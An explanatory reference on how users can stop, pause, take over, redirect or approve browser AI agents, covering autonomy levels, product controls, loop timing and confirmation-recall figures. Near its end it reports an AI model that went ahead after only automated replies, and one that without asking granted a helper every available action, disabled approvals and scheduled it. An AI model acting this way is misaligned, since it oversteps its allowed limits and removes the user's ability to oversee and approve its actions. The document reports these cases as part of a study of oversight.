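# Browser agents that run without user intervention, and the limits on steering them

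## What browser agents are and what a user can do after starting one

A browser agent is an AI system that completes tasks for a user by clicking, typing and navigating on websites. The user writes the request in ordinary language. Several companies released browser agents to the public during 2025, and by late 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offered one, whether inside a browser, as an extension for Google Chrome or on a remote computer. While the agent works, some products let the user take back the mouse at any moment, but others let the user do little except watch or press stop.

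One sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". To carry it out, an agent has to choose dishes, find a shop, search for each ingredient, choose among brands and pack sizes, deal with out-of-stock items, pick a delivery slot and reach the checkout. The request specifies almost none of these choices. A run is one execution of the task, from the request until the agent finishes or the user stops it. It consists of steps, and in each step the agent observes the page, chooses an action and performs it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page from June 2026, tasks usually took 5 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for one wrong choice early on to affect many later ones.

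A chatbot would answer the same request with a recipe and a shopping list, and the user would read the list and then do the shopping. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot's bad output often does harm only when a person acts on it.

Fixed automation scripts also act on websites, but they follow a path that a programmer has written in advance. In *How autonomous does your browser agent need to be?*, Browserbase, a company that sells browser infrastructure to developers, describes a corporate travel tool that combines a script with an agent. The script opens the booking site, enters the dates and filters the flights by company policy. The agent then picks the cheapest flight that lands before 6pm with few enough stops, because nobody can write that choice as a fixed rule about which element to click. The script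 takes over again for the seat and the confirmation. Because users of a browser agent learn what it will do during the run rather than beforehand, they have more reason than someone running a script to want a say while it is going on.

### Five ways to intervene

Mid-task intervention is anything a user does to change a run in progress. Its five kinds are easy to confuse, partly because vendors tend to promise "control" without saying which kind they mean.

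Stopping ends the run but doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as half-filling a basket or paying for an order. Pausing halts the run and keeps its state so that it can continue later. In a takeover, the user operates the browser directly during the run and may then hand control back. For example, the shopper might swap the salmon by hand and leave the delivery slot to the agent. Redirection means telling the agent something new while it works, such as that one guest is vegetarian, and having it carry on from there. Finally, the user can answer an approval request, which the agent makes at an approval gate, a point where it pauses and may continue only if the user agrees. Developers usually put gates before irreversible actions, meaning those the user cannot fully undo, such as sending a message.

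Steering is a kind of intervention that changes what the agent does next without ending the run. Redirecting the agent and taking over from it are both steering. Refusing a request at an approval gate steers a little, since it rules out one action without supplying a better one. Pausing only gives the user time to do one of these things, and stopping does not steer at all. An agent can therefore have a reliable stop button and still be impossible to steer. If a shopper can only stop the agent and sees that it has chosen the wrong fish, they must either accept the fish or abandon the run.

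Approval also differs from the other kinds in that the agent initiates it, so the user gets a say only at moments the developer or the model has chosen. The other kinds depend on the user noticing something, though an agent may also request a takeover, typically at a login page.

Pausing an agent can also be complicated. In May 2026, a developer writing on GitHub as Cheggin complained that the controls in the desktop app of Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, "do not clearly support pausing execution without ending the task". In the proposal, *Add pause and resume controls for an agent mid-task*, Cheggin asked the project to define what "paused" means for the browser automation, background processes and actions already in the queue. Without such a definition, an agent could still carry out a queued click after being paused.

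### The five autonomy levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the usual scale for comparing agents' autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. Under this definition, autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is or how many tools it has. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. Autonomy can be high even if the agent can only use a calculator, as long as it runs all day in the background without supervision. The scale has five levels, L1 to L5, each named for the user's role.

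At L1, the user is an operator who plans and drives the work while the agent helps on demand. At L2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and carry out parts of the task, and the user can edit the agent's plan and, at any time, take control of its work. At L3, the user is a consultant and the agent leads. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes to earlier work, but may not be able to take control directly. At L4, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it cannot proceed alone, for example because it lacks a password or needs sign-off for a consequential action. The agent may display its plan but does not seek feedback on it. At L5, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

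Users lose controls, roughly speaking, as the level on the scale rises. They may lose the ability to take over from the agent at L3, and they largely lose the ability to redirect it at L4. At L5 they can no longer approve its actions and can only stop it.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues write that the risks of the top level of autonomy may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because simple errors can compound over many steps with nobody to intervene. They allow two exceptions, neither of which covers buying groceries on a live website. One is for material so complex that a user's interference would make the result worse, and the other is for closed environments where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

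A browser agent's level on this scale is, on its own, a poor guide to which controls its user has. The definition of L5 combines two properties that can occur separately, that the agent does not need the user and that the user has no way to intervene. The essay's proposed test for assigning a level measures how little help an agent needs, not whether the user can intervene. Testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, and it counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on down the scale. A strong agent with an excellent takeover button would therefore count as L5, even though its user has every control that an L2 collaborator has.

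### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to products that people could use, and Kevin Feng is an author of both works. Their index records 45 fields of information on each of 30 prominent agents: 12 chat applications with tools, 13 platforms on which businesses build agents, and 5 browser-based agents. They rated the browser agents L4 to L5 and described opportunities to intervene during a run as limited. They rated chat-first assistants, which carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message, L1 to L3.

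Staufer and colleagues reported that two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the Browser Use agent, offered "no means for user involvement during execution". Of all 30 agents in the study, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that act autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

The AI Agent Index's entries for the two products are milder than that summary. Both the *Comet* and *Browser Use* entries list a pause and a stop, available at any time, so "no means for user involvement" is wrong if taken literally. However, the annotators did not find a way to steer either agent. The Comet annotator found that the user "doesn't really have any opportunities to take over or give feedback", and could not choose between L4 and L5 because no approval request had come up. The Browser Use entry rates that agent L5.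 The count is also a little uncertain, because the Index's website lists Browser Use under enterprise agents rather than browser agents.

The AI Agent Index's method limits what the finding can show. According to its *Further Details* page, the annotators used only public information and ran no experiments, although they created accounts and tried demos where they could. They gave the 30 developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 sent substantive comments. The Index describes agents as of 31 December 2025. An undocumented control that the annotator did not come across could easily look like a missing one. The Index also included only agents with at least L2 autonomy, so it cannot show how common steerable agents are in general.

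Press reports say Comet asks for approval, although its Index entry marks approval requirements as "not applicable". In November 2025, some weeks before the Index closed, LatestLY quoted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announcing that Comet would ask permission before taking on a task or making a transaction. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025) adds that Comet remembers a permission for the rest of the task. The Technology Express' *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Stronger AI Safeguards* also mentions controls for giving the assistant more guidance as it works, which would be redirection. The Index annotator may have tried an older version, or a task that triggered no prompt. The press reports are thin, so it seems best to treat Comet's approval prompts as established and its redirection as doubtful.

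OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT agent described something very different. It said users could interrupt at any point to clarify their instructions, steer the agent or change the task entirely, and the agent would continue without losing its progress. They could also take over the browser, pause the run, request a progress summary, or stop and keep partial results. Together with the agent's permission requests before consequential actions, these options cover all five kinds of intervention. They are a vendor's promises, but the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry largely supports them. Its annotators found takeover, steering through follow-up messages, and pause and stop, and rated the agent L2 to L4.

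This does not quite contradict the finding about browser agents, because Staufer and colleagues classed ChatGPT agent as a chat application. But it operated websites by clicking and typing, so it was a browser agent by the definition used here. The L4 to L5 result therefore describes a handful of products in one category at the end of 2025, and other browser agents need not fit it.

### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

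Most of the OpenAI products in this literature no longer exist under the names researchers used. OpenAI first offered browser control in Operator, a research preview. In July 2025 it combined Operator with deep research, its tool for producing long, researched answers, to make ChatGPT agent, and it later closed the Operator site. Perplexity had released Comet the week before ChatGPT agent. On 21 October 2025 OpenAI introduced Atlas, a full web browser with ChatGPT built in, which Fortune (2025) described as a bid to become the starting point for going online. Google's competing feature, auto browse, lets its Gemini model operate Chrome, and 9to5Google (2026) reported its launch on 28 January 2026.

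OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August, less than a year after its launch (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Its agentic browsing moved into a new ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). OpenAI also discontinued ChatGPT agent. By about August, a notice at the top of its help page (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*) directed users to ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks that has its own browser on a remote computer.

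After the change, some users could no longer take over the browser, at least for a while. One of them reported in *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required a login, because Work did not let users take over. OpenAI's help page from that month confirms that the remote browser could not sign in to websites at launch. By November it could, and users could take it over.

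On 15 October 2026 OpenAI also gave its Chrome extension control of the user's open tabs. In Chat mode the extension only reads the tabs, but in Work mode it can send messages, fill in forms and download files, often on sites where the user is already signed in (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks ChatGPT to fill in a registration form and "stop before submitting". The user gets to approve the form before it is sent only if the model follows that instruction.

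### The controls on offer now

The table shows what each product's documentation describes. "Not described" means that the vendor's guidance does not mention such a control, but the control may still exist. Most of the evidence on Comet dates from late 2025.

| Product | Stop | Pause | Takeover | Redirection | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work (remote browser) | Yes | Pauses itself when it needs the user | Yes, through a link on request | Not described | New websites by default; consequential actions |
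| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | By taking over, then resuming | Yes, at any time | Not described | Start of the task; sensitive steps |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Not described | Not described | Only by refusing an action | Depends on the mode |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | None seen by the AI Agent Index | Accounts conflict | Yes, but "Always Allow" skips it |
| Browser Use (cloud) | Yes | Yes, with resume | Between two runs | Through a follow-up run | Where the developer adds a checkpoint |

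Of the five, Gemini gives users the clearest way to take over. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan and clicks to start. During the run, the tab in use shows a "Take over task" button, and another button gives the task back. Closing the tab stops the run. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, so being able to take over has some legal and financial importance.

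Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's extension, relies on approval instead. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: Claude pauses before each action, screens its own actions and pauses only when needed, or skips approvals. The second mode is the default in the newer side panel. The older panel can show a plan that the user may send back for changes, but that happens before the run starts. Anthropic advises users to end the task immediately if Claude's behavior looks suspicious.

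According to Perplexity's help text, a company's administrators can turn on an "Always Allow" option in Comet so that the agent acts without confirmation. This removes the approval step that the November 2025 update added.

Browser Use differs from the others because it sells mainly to developers. Its *Update Task* page lists commands to stop, pause and resume a task in its cloud service. For anything more, it tells developers to build in a checkpoint. The first run ends there, the browser stays open for up to 900 seconds, a person does what is necessary in the live window, and a second run continues on the same page. The table does not count this as a takeover because it is a handover between two runs. A checkpoint works well for a payment the developer expected, but it is much less useful to a shopper who notices the wrong fish at a point where nobody planned one.

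The redirection column is the emptiest. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers takeover, confirmations and stopping, but has no equivalent of the 2025 promise that users could change the task midway and keep the progress. Users may well be able to type a correction while the agent works, since all these products have some form of chat. But OpenAI also says that the remote browser keeps running after the user closes the computer, and a user who is away can't correct it.

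## How the agent's working loop leaves little room for the user

A browser agent consists of a language model and software that runs the model in a loop. Anything the user types during the run has an effect only once the software passes it to the model. Some products pass it on within seconds, while others wait until the run is over.

### One step of the loop

The software begins each step by capturing the current page. Some agents take a screenshot, some read the page's structure (the tree of buttons, links and text fields that the browser keeps in memory), and some do both. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent relying on the structure alone can miss what is in images.

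The software then sends the capture to the model, along with the original task and a record of the earlier steps. The model replies with an action, such as clicking the button labelled "Continue". The software carries out the action, and the page changes. The software then adds the action and its result to the record, and the next step starts from the new page.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, write the agent's choice of action as $a_t = \pi(o_t \mid \tau_{0:t-1})$. The observation $o_t$ at step $t$ consists of a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a version of the page structure that browsers prepare for screen readers. The history $\tau_{0:t-1}$ contains the earlier observations and actions, and the policy $\pi$ uses both to choose the next action, $a_t$. The user gives an instruction once, before the first step. In this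 model, a person can intervene through a takeover, performing an action in the agent's place. But the formula has no term for a new instruction. To let users redirect the agent, a developer has to add one, for instance by writing the user's message into the history.

### Where a new message can enter

Suppose the model is about to choose smoked salmon for the Japanese breakfast, and the user types "fresh, not smoked". The software could cancel the model's call and restart it with the message included, so the smoked salmon never reaches the basket. If it holds the message until the next step, the salmon is already in the basket, but the agent can still remove it. If it holds the message until the run ends, the agent may already have placed the order.

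Some agent software offers a choice of when a message reaches the agent. Docker's *api server* page, which covers agents in general rather than browser agents, lists a "steer" command that adds a message to the turn in progress and a "followup" command that queues it until the turn has finished.

Browser Use is a useful case because its code and documentation are public. Its *Lifecycle Hooks* describes two points in each step of the 0.x versions where a developer's own code can run, one before the agent processes the page and decides what to do, and one after it has performed all of that step's actions. At either point, the code can pause the agent, resume it or queue a new task with `add_new_task()`. No hook runs between two actions of the same step.

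These hooks are for developers, and a user gets a text box for corrections only if somebody builds one. Browser Use also advises against putting anything slow in a hook, because hooks run in the agent's thread and hold up its work. Waiting for a person to type is very slow, but the company's own sample code pauses at a certain page until someone presses Enter.

Developers can also pause, resume and stop the agent from outside the loop. One sample program, archived in the software directory Glama, runs the agent in a separate thread so that a menu can call all three functions while the agent works. None of these functions can give the agent a new instruction. To do that, the sample in Browser Use's *Follow up tasks* calls `add_new_task()` after the first run has returned, then starts a second run. Version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026, keeps this order. A developer adds a task and calls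 the run function again, with a setting that keeps the same page open between runs (Zunic, 2026, *browser-use 1.0.8*).

Browser Use's cloud service, where the company runs the agent, does accept messages during a run. Its *Queue Session Message* explains that a message to a busy session waits in a queue and becomes the next turn. If the sender marks the message as an interruption, the service cancels the active run and handles the message immediately afterwards. Cancellation is only "best-effort", and if it fails, the message waits for the current turn to finish.

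This kind of interruption comes close to steering, since the session keeps its conversation and usually its open page, but it ends one run and starts another. It is still better than what the service offered in April 2026. According to Browser Use's *follow up tasks* page, each follow-up then started a new agent that shared the previous agent's browser but none of its context, so a message like "no, the other one" would have been useless.

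The agent code in Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, deals with pausing more thoroughly. Every agent task has a state, such as acting, reflecting, paused by the user or waiting on the user. When the user pauses a task, the software can cancel the actions in progress, and it refuses new ones. When the user resumes it, the task returns to reflecting rather than acting, so the cancelled actions do not continue. Cheggin wanted this sort of definition for Browser Use's desktop app. Pausing is still hard to get right, and a comment in the code describes a "subtle bug" in which the cancelled actions are slow to stop and the user has already resumed the task, so the software could treat their late result as the result of newer actions.

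GDP Labs' *Browser Use Agent* describes a product built on Browser Use that has no explicit pause. The user can open the live browser to log in or solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), but the agent continues to its next step without waiting and may not detect what the user has done.

The loop does not require these restrictions. Potato's *Live Agent Interaction* describes an annotation tool that lets people send a web agent instructions while it works. Skyvern's *monitor a run* describes how the agent pauses when a user takes control of the browser, until the user hands control back. Browser Use also has a terminal app that follows the pattern of coding assistants that people can watch and steer.

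### What narrows the opening further

Batching actions makes a step harder to interrupt. According to Browser Use's *All Parameters*, a 0.x agent can perform up to four actions in one step by default, with half a second between them, and it ends the batch early if the page changes. The agent can therefore fill in three fields and press Submit in a single step. About a second and a half passes between the first field and the click, plus the time the actions take. If the user sends a correction in that time, it reaches the model after the agent has submitted the form.

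As Zunic describes it, the model in version 1.0 writes a block of Python code instead of picking from a list of actions. The software runs the code in the browser and sends the output back to the model. One block can open a tab, click something and run more code on the page. Because code can contain loops, a single step can now include far more than four actions.

Agents can also work in several tabs, although a person can watch only one or two. Chromium lets one task control multiple tabs and records how long they were visible and how long they were hidden, so its developers evidently expect some work to happen out of sight. Simultaneous runs are even harder to follow, and Browser Use says new customers of its cloud service can run ten browsers at once for free.

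A scheduled run may have nobody watching it. OpenAI let users of ChatGPT agent repeat a finished task daily, weekly or monthly, and Browser Use has added scheduling to its cloud agents.

When the browser runs remotely, the user also has to find the right window. Zunic explains that version 1.0 uses a cloud browser unless the developer chooses otherwise, and that it prints a link to the live view among the program's diagnostic messages. A developer can make the view open automatically, but someone using a finished product may never see the link.

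Finally, the page may change while the model is deciding what to do. Browser Use's 0.x agent waits a fraction of a second for a page to load before capturing it, which helps with slow pages but not with later changes, such as a delivery slot selling out five seconds after the capture. The model chooses its click from the capture, so the click can land on a page that no longer matches. The user's messages can go out of date in the same way. If the user writes "Take the second one" and the agent then sorts the list by price, the second item may no longer be the one the user meant.

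### How many seconds the user has

How much this matters depends on how long a step takes. As an illustration, this reference calculated step times from the interaction data of Guo and colleagues. The agent took an average of 7.1 steps in 93.1 seconds on standard tasks, or about 13 seconds a step. On tasks that the participants chose themselves, it took 6.1 steps in 71.7 seconds, or about 12 seconds a step.

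If the word "non-refundable" appears on the page two steps before an irreversible click, and each step takes 13 seconds, the user has about 26 seconds to press stop. If the software reads messages between steps, the user has only about 13 seconds to send a correction, because it has to arrive before the last step begins, when the model chooses the click.

Faster agents leave the user less time to intervene. Browser Use's *Changelog* reports 20 steps a minute, or 3 seconds a step, with a model the company trained for browser work and released around October 2025.

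| Step time | Where the figure comes from | Time to press stop | Time to send a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.1 s | Guo and colleagues, standard tasks | 26 s | 13 s |
| 11.8 s | Guo and colleagues, participants' own tasks | 24 s | 12 s |
| 3 s | Browser Use, around October 2025 | 6 s | 3 s |
| 2 s | Assumption | 4 s | 2 s |

In this time the user has to notice the warning, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Six seconds might be enough for someone already watching with the pointer over the stop button, but three is hardly enough to type a sentence. If the software reads messages only after the run, even a quick correction arrives too late.

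Step times vary a lot around these averages, since a slow page or a long deliberation can make a step much longer. An agent can also batch the warning and the click into the same step, which leaves the user almost no time to intervene even when the average step is slow.

Current step times are hard to find. Browser Use says its BU 2.0 model takes 62 seconds per task on average, against 104 to 196 seconds for three models from other companies, but it does not say how many steps the tasks took. OpenAI estimates that a ChatGPT agent task takes 5 to 30 minutes, also without giving the number of steps. Browser Use now sells a faster setting, BU Ultrafast, but gives no step time for it. The 3-second figure comes from a vendor and is over a year old, so today's fastest agents may be closer to the 2-second row than that figure suggests.

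### Why developers build agents this way

The most obvious reason is that users want to get on with something else. Browser Use's slogan is "Tell your computer what to do, and it gets it done", and an agent that needs constant supervision does not really do that. Shapira and colleagues, who study the security of these agents, describe their purpose as completing tasks with minimal human intervention. They observe that stronger protections often take away the autonomy that makes the agents valuable. Guo and colleagues add that agents which do stop to check often pick the wrong moment or ask too often, so adding more stops may well make the product more annoying without improving oversight.

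Waiting for a person also takes time. A 62-second task that waits five minutes for an answer takes nearly six times as long. The wait costs little money, however. Browser Use charges 6 cents per browser-hour, so keeping a cloud browser open for 15 minutes while someone decides costs about 1.5 cents. Browser Use also says that idle agent browsers do not count towards a customer's limit on simultaneous sessions.

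In its changelog, Browser Use justifies letting its agents write code by arguing that the latest models do best when developers give them freedom instead of a fixed menu of actions. This argument is about how developers should build the software around a model, not whether users should be able to interrupt the agent. As a side effect, letting agents write code makes their steps longer and less predictable.

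Benchmarks probably also give developers who optimise for them little reason to work on steering. Browser Use publishes its models' accuracy, average task duration and cost per task. Letting a user redirect the agent halfway through improves none of these numbers, and waiting for a reply makes the duration worse. The test that Feng and colleagues proposed for autonomy levels also begins by running the agent alone. The effect on developers is an inference, and it does not show that any of them left steering out because of benchmarks.

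The kind of customer may also matter, though this too is an inference. The basic pattern in Browser Use's cloud documentation is to create a run, check its status until it ends and then fetch the result. This suits a company whose own program sends off tasks in bulk, with no person who might change their mind partway through. Browser Use has still added the option to interrupt, so it presumably sees some demand for it.

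### Stopping is not undoing

Every product in the earlier table has a stop function, but it acts only on the agent. Once the agent submits a form, the website's server may create an account, charge a card or send an email, and stopping the run afterwards does not prevent or undo these actions.

Chromium's stop function cancels the actions in progress, releases the tabs and records how the task ended. It does not reverse actions that have already finished, and a browser has no general way to take back what it has sent.

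If the user presses stop while the agent is filling in a registration form, they lose a half-filled form, but a few seconds later they are already registered. If they press stop after the browser has sent the form but before the confirmation page loads, the run stops with the form still on the screen, and they can easily conclude that nothing happened.

A stop may also take a moment to work. Browserbase's *Stop a Run* describes the command as a request, after which the run winds down before its status changes to stopped. The displayed status is not always reliable, and Browser Use had to fix a bug that briefly showed cancelled runs as completed. The company also warns that a run continues on its servers if customers only close their own program or it times out.

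Stopping a task can also be irreversible. In an older version of Browser Use's cloud service, according to its *stop task* page, users could not resume a stopped task, so anyone who stopped one over a false alarm lost all the progress so far. Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that users sometimes stopped the agent before anything had gone wrong, to avoid mistakes they could not recover from, especially in tasks they had already had to repeat.

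After an agent stops, the user needs to find out what it has already done before trying again. Browser Use gives similar advice for its replay feature, which repeats the clicks of an earlier run with new data. In its example, the agent fills in a form to request a copy of an invoice. If the page has changed since the original run, the replay stops at the first step it cannot match, but the steps before that have already run. Browser Use therefore tells users to check whether the form was submitted before they run the agent again. This check matters more for a grocery order than for an invoice request, because a second order would charge the user twice.

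## Which actions the agent stops to ask about

Few browser agents let the user redirect a run. The main substitute is the approval gate, where the agent decides when to ask the user. For example, when a shopper requests a Japanese breakfast, the agent picks a shop, a kind of salmon and a delivery slot without asking, then seeks approval at the checkout. If the agent does not treat placing the order as an action that needs approval, it does not ask, and the shopper may find out only from a confirmation email.

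### Gates in the model and gates in the software

Developers can train the model to recognise a consequential action and ask the user before taking it, but the agent then stops only when the model decides to ask. Alternatively, they can have the surrounding software check each proposed action and hold some back until the user agrees, whatever the model has decided.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) describes a model that developers can build browser agents on. Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as purchases, downloads and messages, and to request confirmation when the developer's instructions call for it. A separate safety system observes the model's actions, blocks some of them, and requires confirmation for certain types, including payments, access to health or financial records, and changes to files. Google's terms forbid developers to bypass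 a required confirmation, which suggests that a developer's software could bypass it.

Software can check a website's address much more reliably than it can predict what an action will do. A simple rule can stop the agent at every new site, but it can't identify which of two "Continue" buttons places an order. A model often can, but it sometimes makes mistakes. Google's safety system has to make a similar judgement when it sorts actions by type, so it presumably makes mistakes too. The model card gives no error rate for either layer.

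OpenAI used to train one fixed confirmation policy into its models. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), in March 2026 it began writing the policy into the system message, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and training the model to follow the policy it finds there. This lets OpenAI fix a bad policy quickly, and developers can write their own. The same mechanism could let users make the policy stricter, for example by having the agent ask about every substitution in a grocery order, but OpenAI did not launch this option with the model.

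A policy in the system message still works only if the model follows it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which the model faced difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. The model often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%). It sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages in reply (27%), and in some of those cases it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. A gate in the software would have held the action until a person answered. Browser agents might have the same weakness, but the percentages do not carry over to them because hacking challenges are very different from tasks like grocery shopping.

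### How often the agent asks when it should

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the product's launch, contains an early published measurement of "confirmation recall", the percentage of relevant actions before which the agent correctly asked the user. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%, about the same as two versions of its predecessor, Operator, which scored 90.8% and 92.1%.

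OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate because a large fraction of the failures were false negatives, which presumably means the agent had asked and the test failed to register it. OpenAI does not say how large the fraction was.

The agent did much better on three critical classes of action. It asked 100.0% of the time before completing financial transactions and before editing permissions, such as those on a shared document, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes communications. A score of 99.9% requires at least 667 trials, although OpenAI may have run a small number of tasks many times.

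OpenAI does not explain the gap between these scores and the general one. The critical actions are probably easier to recognise, since a payment page shows a total and a card number, and a sharing dialog lists the people who will get access. Other relevant actions can look harmless, such as submitting a form that also commits the user to a cancellation fee. Developers also have more reason to train heavily on payments than on newsletter sign-ups.

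Later scores are a little higher, but they are not directly comparable with the 91.0% because OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in March 2026. On the new test, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking both had a recall of 0.94 for general confirmations, and GPT-5.3 Codex had 0.91. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, reports 0.94 again for GPT-5.5. That model kept a perfect score on financial transactions, but its score on high-stakes communications was 0.98, down from 1.00 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which means it failed to ask before about 2 in 100 of these messages.

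These recall scores don't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score perfectly but be too annoying to use. OpenAI checks ordinary ChatGPT conversations for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", but it publishes no matching figure alongside its recall scores for computer use.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with and without the confirmation policy. In deliberately tricky workplace tasks, the policy cut Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, only from 3.4% to 3.0%. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, it cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. The policy seems to help most when the model has a high rate of misaligned outcomes without it.

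### The chance of missing at least one request

A recall of 91% sounds high, but a long task may contain several actions that need approval. Suppose the agent asks before each one with probability $r$, and that its misses are independent. The chance that it misses at least one of $n$ requests is then

$$1 - r^n$$

An agent that registers a user for five evening classes must submit five forms. At 91% recall, the chance that it fails to ask before at least one submission is $1 - 0.91^5$, or about 38%.

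| Recall | Where the figure comes from | 1 gate | 5 gates | 10 gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | ChatGPT agent, all relevant actions | 9% | 38% | 61% |
| 94% | GPT-5.5, general confirmations | 6% | 27% | 46% |
| 98% | GPT-5.5, high-stakes communications | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 99.9% | ChatGPT agent, high-stakes communications | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

The 38% is probably too high for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI considers the 91.0% recall an underestimate. If half of the recorded failures were errors in the test, the true recall would be 95.5%, and the chance of at least one miss over five gates would fall to 21%.

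The misses may also not be independent. The five registration forms resemble one another, and a model that treats the first as routine will probably treat the rest the same way. In the extreme case, the agent asks either all five times or never, so the chance of at least one miss is only 9%, but any run with a miss has five. If the misses were independent, the agent would miss all five only about six times in a million. Misses could in theory also be spread out so that no run has more than one, which would raise the chance of at least one to 45%. Clustering seems more likely for similar actions, and it would mean that fewer runs contain a miss than if misses were independent, but that those runs contain more misses on average.

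These percentages are the chance that the agent acts without asking the user when it should have asked. The chance of an unwanted action is lower, because the user would have approved some of those actions.

### Permission settings in two Chrome extensions

Users can also reduce how often the agent stops to ask. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) describes the settings in the October 2026 update. ChatGPT asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site once, always allow it or allow all sites. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *ChatGPT更新Chrome分頁協作，讀取網站前怎麼授權？*, adds that the prompts for individual sites stop once the user has allowed all of them. But ChatGPT asks every time it wants access to the browsing history, and the user cannot grant that access permanently.

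One site permission can cover several actions. According to OpenAI's page *Codex Chrome extension*, which predates the October update, the permission prompt depends on the site's host name, such as example.com, and the user can allow a site for the length of the current chat. One "yes" to a grocery site could therefore cover the search, the choice of salmon and the delivery slot. The page labels the setting that removes all these prompts "Elevated Risk".

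According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT also asks the user before it shares personal information, makes a purchase, deletes data, changes account permissions or sends a message. It asks immediately before sending sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. The page covers the desktop app's built-in browser, but OpenAI says the same confirmation requirements apply to its other browser tasks.

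Claude in Chrome also combines permissions for sites and for actions, but it draws the lines in different places.

| Setting | ChatGPT extension | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | Yes | Yes |
| Always allow one site | Yes | Yes |
| Broadest permission | All websites | Skip all approvals |
| Still asks on an always-allowed site | Purchases, messages, deletions, account permissions, personal data | Downloads, potentially sensitive data, granting authorizations |
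| Purchases | After approval | Prohibited |

In every mode, Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts, and permanently deleting files or messages. Claude can fill the basket for the Japanese breakfast, but the user has to pay. Prohibiting purchases is safer than asking for approval in that nobody can approve a bad one by mistake, but it leaves the user to finish the task. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT agent to refuse riskier financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts. It reported that the agent correctly refused high-stakes financial tasks in 89.0% of tests, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator.

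Anthropic's guide contradicts itself about the "Skip all approvals" mode. It says that Claude does not pause to ask in this mode, but also that some actions, including entering potentially sensitive information into websites, need explicit permission in every mode. A user who wants Claude to enter an insurance number cannot tell from the guide whether Claude would ask first. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* says that Claude asks before accessing financial sites, but not whether it does so in "Skip all approvals" mode.

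Neither extension lets the user write a rule like "ask me about substitutions, but not about brands". OpenAI offers somewhat finer settings for apps that users connect to ChatGPT. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options such as "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read information without asking. For Chrome, its *Using your computer and browser* describes settings for each website, and users can review the sites they have allowed and remove any they no longer need.

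Administrators of ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can set site rules that users cannot override. Digital Matters reports that these rules do not apply when ChatGPT operates a browser through Computer Use, a separate feature for controlling desktop apps. ChatGPT could therefore still use a payroll site that a company has blocked in the extension.

An agent can also weaken the approval checks. In a simulation, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo tasks from its staff's coding work. In one, a user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes. Without asking, Astra gave the helper access to every available action across the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled the helper to run. Anthropic lists changes to permission settings among the actions that always need the user's explicit permission.

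### Approval fatigue and review by a second model

If the agent asks too often, people may start to approve requests without reading them. The best figures on this approval fatigue come from a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, which by default asks before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve.

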